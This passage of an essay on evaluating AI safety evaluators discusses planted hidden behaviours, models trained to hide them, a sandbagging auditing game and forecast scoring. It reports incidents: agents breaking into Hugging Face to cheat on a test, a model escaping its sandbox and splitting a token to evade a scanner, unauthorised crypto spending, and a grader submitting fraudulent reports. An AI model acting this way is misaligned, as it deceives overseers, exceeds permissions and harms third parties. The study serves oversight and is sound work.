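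Sheshadri and colleagues got round this by using an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The behaviours included always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each one in two ways, by training the model on invented documents that described the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

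The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, 35.5% of attempts succeeded. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It used a helper model to write many text fragments, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped less, and they slightly worsened results on average for the models with the stronger training against confession.

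The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training. A company that found 9 real flaws would estimate about 18 in total using the first rate and about 41 using the second.

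The choice of behaviour mattered as well. Using only conversation, the investigator detected a model's unusual concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but detected a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. Whoever chooses the flaws can therefore largely determine how good the evaluators look. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that this narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. If so, estimates of how many flaws evaluators miss will usually be too low when they are based on planted flaws.

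### Why the test needs innocent models

An evaluator who calls every model dangerous will find every planted flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) guarded against this by including harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared the models, and the blue team played the evaluators.

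The red team trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly identified all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

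The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training the sandbagger it had missed on a single correct answer restored that model's hidden ability. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

The game was deliberately hard, since the red team had trained the models to fool evaluators. A model that began sandbagging on its own might reveal it in its written reasoning. The researchers point out that one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, 240 person-hours is more than many outside testers get, and the result is a good reason to count false alarms as well as discoveries.

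Evaluators could game a seeded test by learning to recognise planted flaws, for example by the traces that narrow training leaves. Suppose the evaluators in the opening example learn to do this and find 18 of the 20 planted flaws, but still only 9 real ones. The formula now gives 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 real flaws, with 1 unseen. The model still has 15, so the estimate is now more reassuring but less accurate. Managers could get the same result by planting flaws that are easy to find. It would help if outsiders planted the flaws, using several methods, and kept the details from everyone involved in the release.

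### Comparing two teams

A company can also estimate the number of unseen flaws without planting any, by having two teams search the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The team with 10 found half of the other's 12, so it has presumably found about half of all the flaws. That gives

total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so an estimated 4 remain that neither team has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next.

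The method has the advantage of using real flaws, but it assumes that all of them are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones. Suppose a model has 10 obvious flaws, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average each team finds 11 flaws, with about 8.3 in common, so together they find 13.7 different flaws. The formula gives a total of 14.6, which implies that about one flaw is still unseen, when the actual number is about 16.

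Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, and a flaw that neither team's methods can detect doesn't affect it. Two teams that trained at the same company and use the same software will share more blind spots than two that work differently. In AuditBench, giving the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, helped it notice excessive agreement in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17, but it noticed the concern for animals in only 37 instead of 60. A company should want its two teams to find different things, as these methods did.

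The teams could also game the estimate by talking to each other. If the team with 12 flaws shares four that the other team missed, the other team will report 14, with 10 in common. The formula then gives 12 × 14 ÷ 10 = 16.8, so less than one flaw seems to remain undiscovered. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw, and counting more of them as the same lowers the estimate. A referee who gains nothing from a low estimate should make that decision after both teams have submitted their findings.

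### Had testing foreseen OpenAI's incidents?

Escaped flaws, meaning those that come to light after release, seem to offer a more realistic test of evaluators because nobody has to invent them. OpenAI published an unusually large number of incidents in 2026. Many happened during training or internal testing, so they were not strictly escapes, but they can still show whether evaluators had anticipated the danger.

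OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in to May 12, when an agent in training left a note on an internal software server asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they turned the server into a message board. On May 26 one of them used the server to reach the internet. On July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team then rebuilt the server, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and used them to break in.

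The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test in which models attack software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right code but carried on because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. They therefore attacked another company largely to pass a check that OpenAI's version of the grader did not make.

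An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

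The tendency to cheat was not a surprise either. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites UK AI Security Institute findings that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on 12.6% of its tests and Claude Mythos Preview on 7.8%. Sol took part in the break-in, though an unreleased model did most of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in one training run, models had sometimes received rewards after exploiting their surroundings. Staff had seen parts of the danger, but nobody had put them together. If evaluators were judged only by the number of flaws that got past evaluation, the team that noticed the problem in May would be blamed as much as anyone who overlooked it.

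In another case, the tests really had missed the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. It was told to post results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token in two to get past the scanner. OpenAI's existing evaluations had caught none of this because they suited models that worked for shorter periods.

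A useful review would therefore separate incidents that evaluators did not foresee, incidents they foresaw but nobody acted on, and incidents that happened despite a reasonable response. The incident with the long-running model belongs in the first group, and the Hugging Face break-in belongs mostly in the second. Only the first group is clearly evidence of weak evaluation.

### Why counting escaped flaws is misleading

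Flaws that evaluators miss often come to light too late to be much help in judging their work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. On June 26, for example, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. A company may therefore not learn how well its evaluators did on one model until after they have finished testing the next.

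Even incidents much more common than catastrophes are too rare to separate good evaluators from bad ones. Suppose one team's models average one serious incident a year and a careless team's average two. If incidents happen independently, the better team will have at least as many as the careless one in about 39% of years. A manager who gave the bonus to the team with fewer incidents would often reward the wrong team or have to split the bonus.

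Companies may also not report what they know. Starting in mid-May, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after outside researchers documented it and Reuters reported it. The company said it had kept quiet because the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported new data showing that the agents' activity was more widespread than people had believed.

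On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for disclosing such cases, with six reports. A month later the total was 19. Most of the incidents dated from the spring, so the increase mainly reflects what OpenAI had found and chosen to publish, not a sudden decline in its models' behaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, so a company with none on record may just not have looked.

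Escaped flaws are a dangerous target because the easiest way to record fewer is to stop searching for them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses reasoning models to find unknown failures from the way users respond. A company that adopted it would learn more about its models but, at least for a while, have a worse record. Staff can also lower the count by putting incidents in a different category. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a result of models resorting to misaligned strategies. If a bonus had depended on the number of misalignment incidents, someone would have had a reason to keep the original label.

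### Scoring evaluators' forecasts

Instead of waiting to blame evaluators for failures, a company can ask them beforehand how likely each failure is. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast it is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here are three forecasts that an evaluator might make before a release.

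| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past the biology safeguards within two weeks | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The model breaks out of a sandbox in its first month of internal use | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| A repeat of the cyber tests finds an ability the first team missed | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.14 ÷ 3, or about 0.05.

Forecasters get the best average Brier score by stating what they really believe. An evaluator who thinks a failure has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 by saying so, 0.10 by saying 0% and 0.13 by saying 30%, where lower is better. A forecast also gives executives more information than a pass. Two evaluators might both recommend a release when one thinks the chance of a serious failure is 2% and the other thinks it is 20%, and executives ought to know which estimate is behind a recommendation.

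However, the incentive almost disappears for rare events. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance, an evaluator who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.0100, a difference too small to notice in a performance review. A logarithmic score, another common method, gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens. This discourages false certainty, but under any scoring rule, it takes a great many forecasts to show whether 1% was a better estimate than 0.1%.

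Forecasts can also change what happens. If an evaluator forecasts a 70% chance that a model will break out of its sandbox, and the company responds by strengthening the sandbox, the evaluator may get a bad score for a useful warning. Evaluators should therefore make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a breakout if the company keeps its current sandbox, and the company should score only the forecasts whose conditions were met. But the company would then never learn whether the most effective warnings were right, because it would have acted on them and changed the conditions.

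Evaluators could improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so someone else should write the questions and decide the outcomes. The most useful questions are ones a company can settle within weeks, such as what a second team will find. These provide enough results to compare evaluators and don't depend on the company admitting to an incident months later.

There is little public evidence on how well AI evaluators forecast. The sandbagging game comes fairly close to testing this, because the blue team had to state how confident it was that each model was sandbagging. To win, it needed at least 90% confidence for each real sandbagger and no more than 50% for each harmless model. Yu and colleagues complain that safety benchmarks, by contrast, typically give no confidence interval, and that some call a failure rate a probability although it describes only the prompts tested.

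### Counting the decisions that change

A company could judge its evaluators by counting how often their findings change a decision, since evaluation is supposed to help people decide what to do. For example, OpenAI paused access to the long-running model after staff saw it getting round restrictions. It then built new evaluations from the failures and added a monitor that could interrupt the model's work. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. OpenAI also reports that models which improved on the new tests behaved more safely in real use, so the tests were measuring something that mattered.

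But whether a finding changes a decision depends partly on the people who receive it. The team that noticed the agents' message board in late May found one of the most important facts of the year, but almost eight weeks passed before OpenAI began stopping the evaluations. By this measure, the team would have achieved nothing. Careful work that confirms an existing plan would also count for nothing, even if executives had good reason to want it.

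Evaluators judged by whether they change decisions could exaggerate risks, or recommend so many small precautions that managers are bound to accept some of them. Friendly managers could help by proposing a slightly unsafe plan and letting the evaluators correct it. Executives could limit this by writing down, before a test, which results would lead them to delay a release or add safeguards. A test would then count as useful if some possible result would have changed the decision, even if the actual result did not.

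The time between a warning and a decision is a better measure of managers than of evaluators. Since the break-in, OpenAI has required staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its monitors' most serious alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An outsider with access to the records could check how often staff meet that limit without judging how dangerous each model was. Staff could meet it by dismissing alerts too readily, so someone would also need to review a sample of the dismissals.

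### Judging the reports

Evaluators have more control over the quality of their reports than over what others do with them. In a good report, evaluators state what they tested, how many attempts they made, what they left out and how sure they are. Published work often falls short. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they divided them.

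Outside reviewers could grade reports without knowing whether the results were good news for the company. The referee in the sandbagging game did something similar. Every accusation needed evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility, so a correct guess with a poor explanation was not enough to win.

A clear and thorough report can also be false. According to Forlini, one of OpenAI's automated graders, an AI model that assesses other models' work, tried on October 6 to upload fraudulent reports on what it had found in an evaluation. Human evaluators can also learn what reviewers like and fill their reports with standard warnings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. Reviewers of evaluation reports need the same records. They could try to trace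 a few randomly chosen claims from each report to the logs, a check that would be harder to pass with good writing alone.

### A workable combination

These measures have different weaknesses, so a company could use several together without relying heavily on any of them. An outside group could run a seeded exercise a few times a year, with harmless models mixed in. It would have to combine results from several exercises to estimate the detection rate precisely. If evaluators found 48 planted flaws out of 80, the same 60% as before, the plausible range for their true rate would narrow to roughly 49–71%. The exercises should take place between launches, since outside testers have too little time with a new model to spend any of it looking for planted flaws. But the exercises would then measure only how well people search when they are not in a hurry.

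For each major release, two teams with different methods would search separately for flaws and send their findings to a referee before comparing notes. They would also forecast what the other team, outside testers and early users would find. The company would use the overlap between the two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws remained, and would treat that estimate as a minimum. If the estimate were 4, executives should assume at least 4 remained, and an estimate of zero would not prove that the search was complete.

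After an incident, reviewers would try to find out when someone could first have foreseen it and what happened to any warning. Evaluators should face no penalty for a flaw they missed in good faith, particularly if they report it themselves. Otherwise the people best placed to notice a mistake would have a reason to hide it.

Probably none of these measures would stay reliable if evaluators' pay depended on them. A bonus for finding planted flaws would encourage evaluators to study how people plant them. If teams were rewarded when the overlap between their findings suggested that few flaws remained, they would have a reason to share findings. A bonus for few escaped flaws would discourage everyone from looking for them, and rewarding evaluators for changing decisions would encourage them to be alarmist. In each case the company would lose information as well as money, because it relies on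 the same figures to estimate how many flaws remain. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also supports this doubt, since the part of an evaluator's job that is hardest to measure is also the part a company most needs.

It might be safe to pay evaluators a small bonus for accurate forecasts if outsiders wrote the questions and settled the answers, though evaluators would then spend more time on the questions that counted. Accuracy in back-checks is the best candidate for a bonus, since one probably helped in Gujarat. If evaluators don't know which results someone will check, they can't easily improve that score except by measuring carefully and reporting what they find. But this bonus would reward only the accuracy of what they report, so an evaluator who ran three easy tests accurately would do very well.

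A fixed salary therefore seems the safest basis for most of an evaluator's pay, with accuracy either required to keep the job or rewarded with a modest bonus. Even then, as Austin warned, staff may assume that any figure their managers can see will eventually affect their careers. The outside group that runs the seeded exercises could give individual results only to the evaluators concerned and combined results to the company, so that managers would have to read evaluators' work to decide whom to promote.
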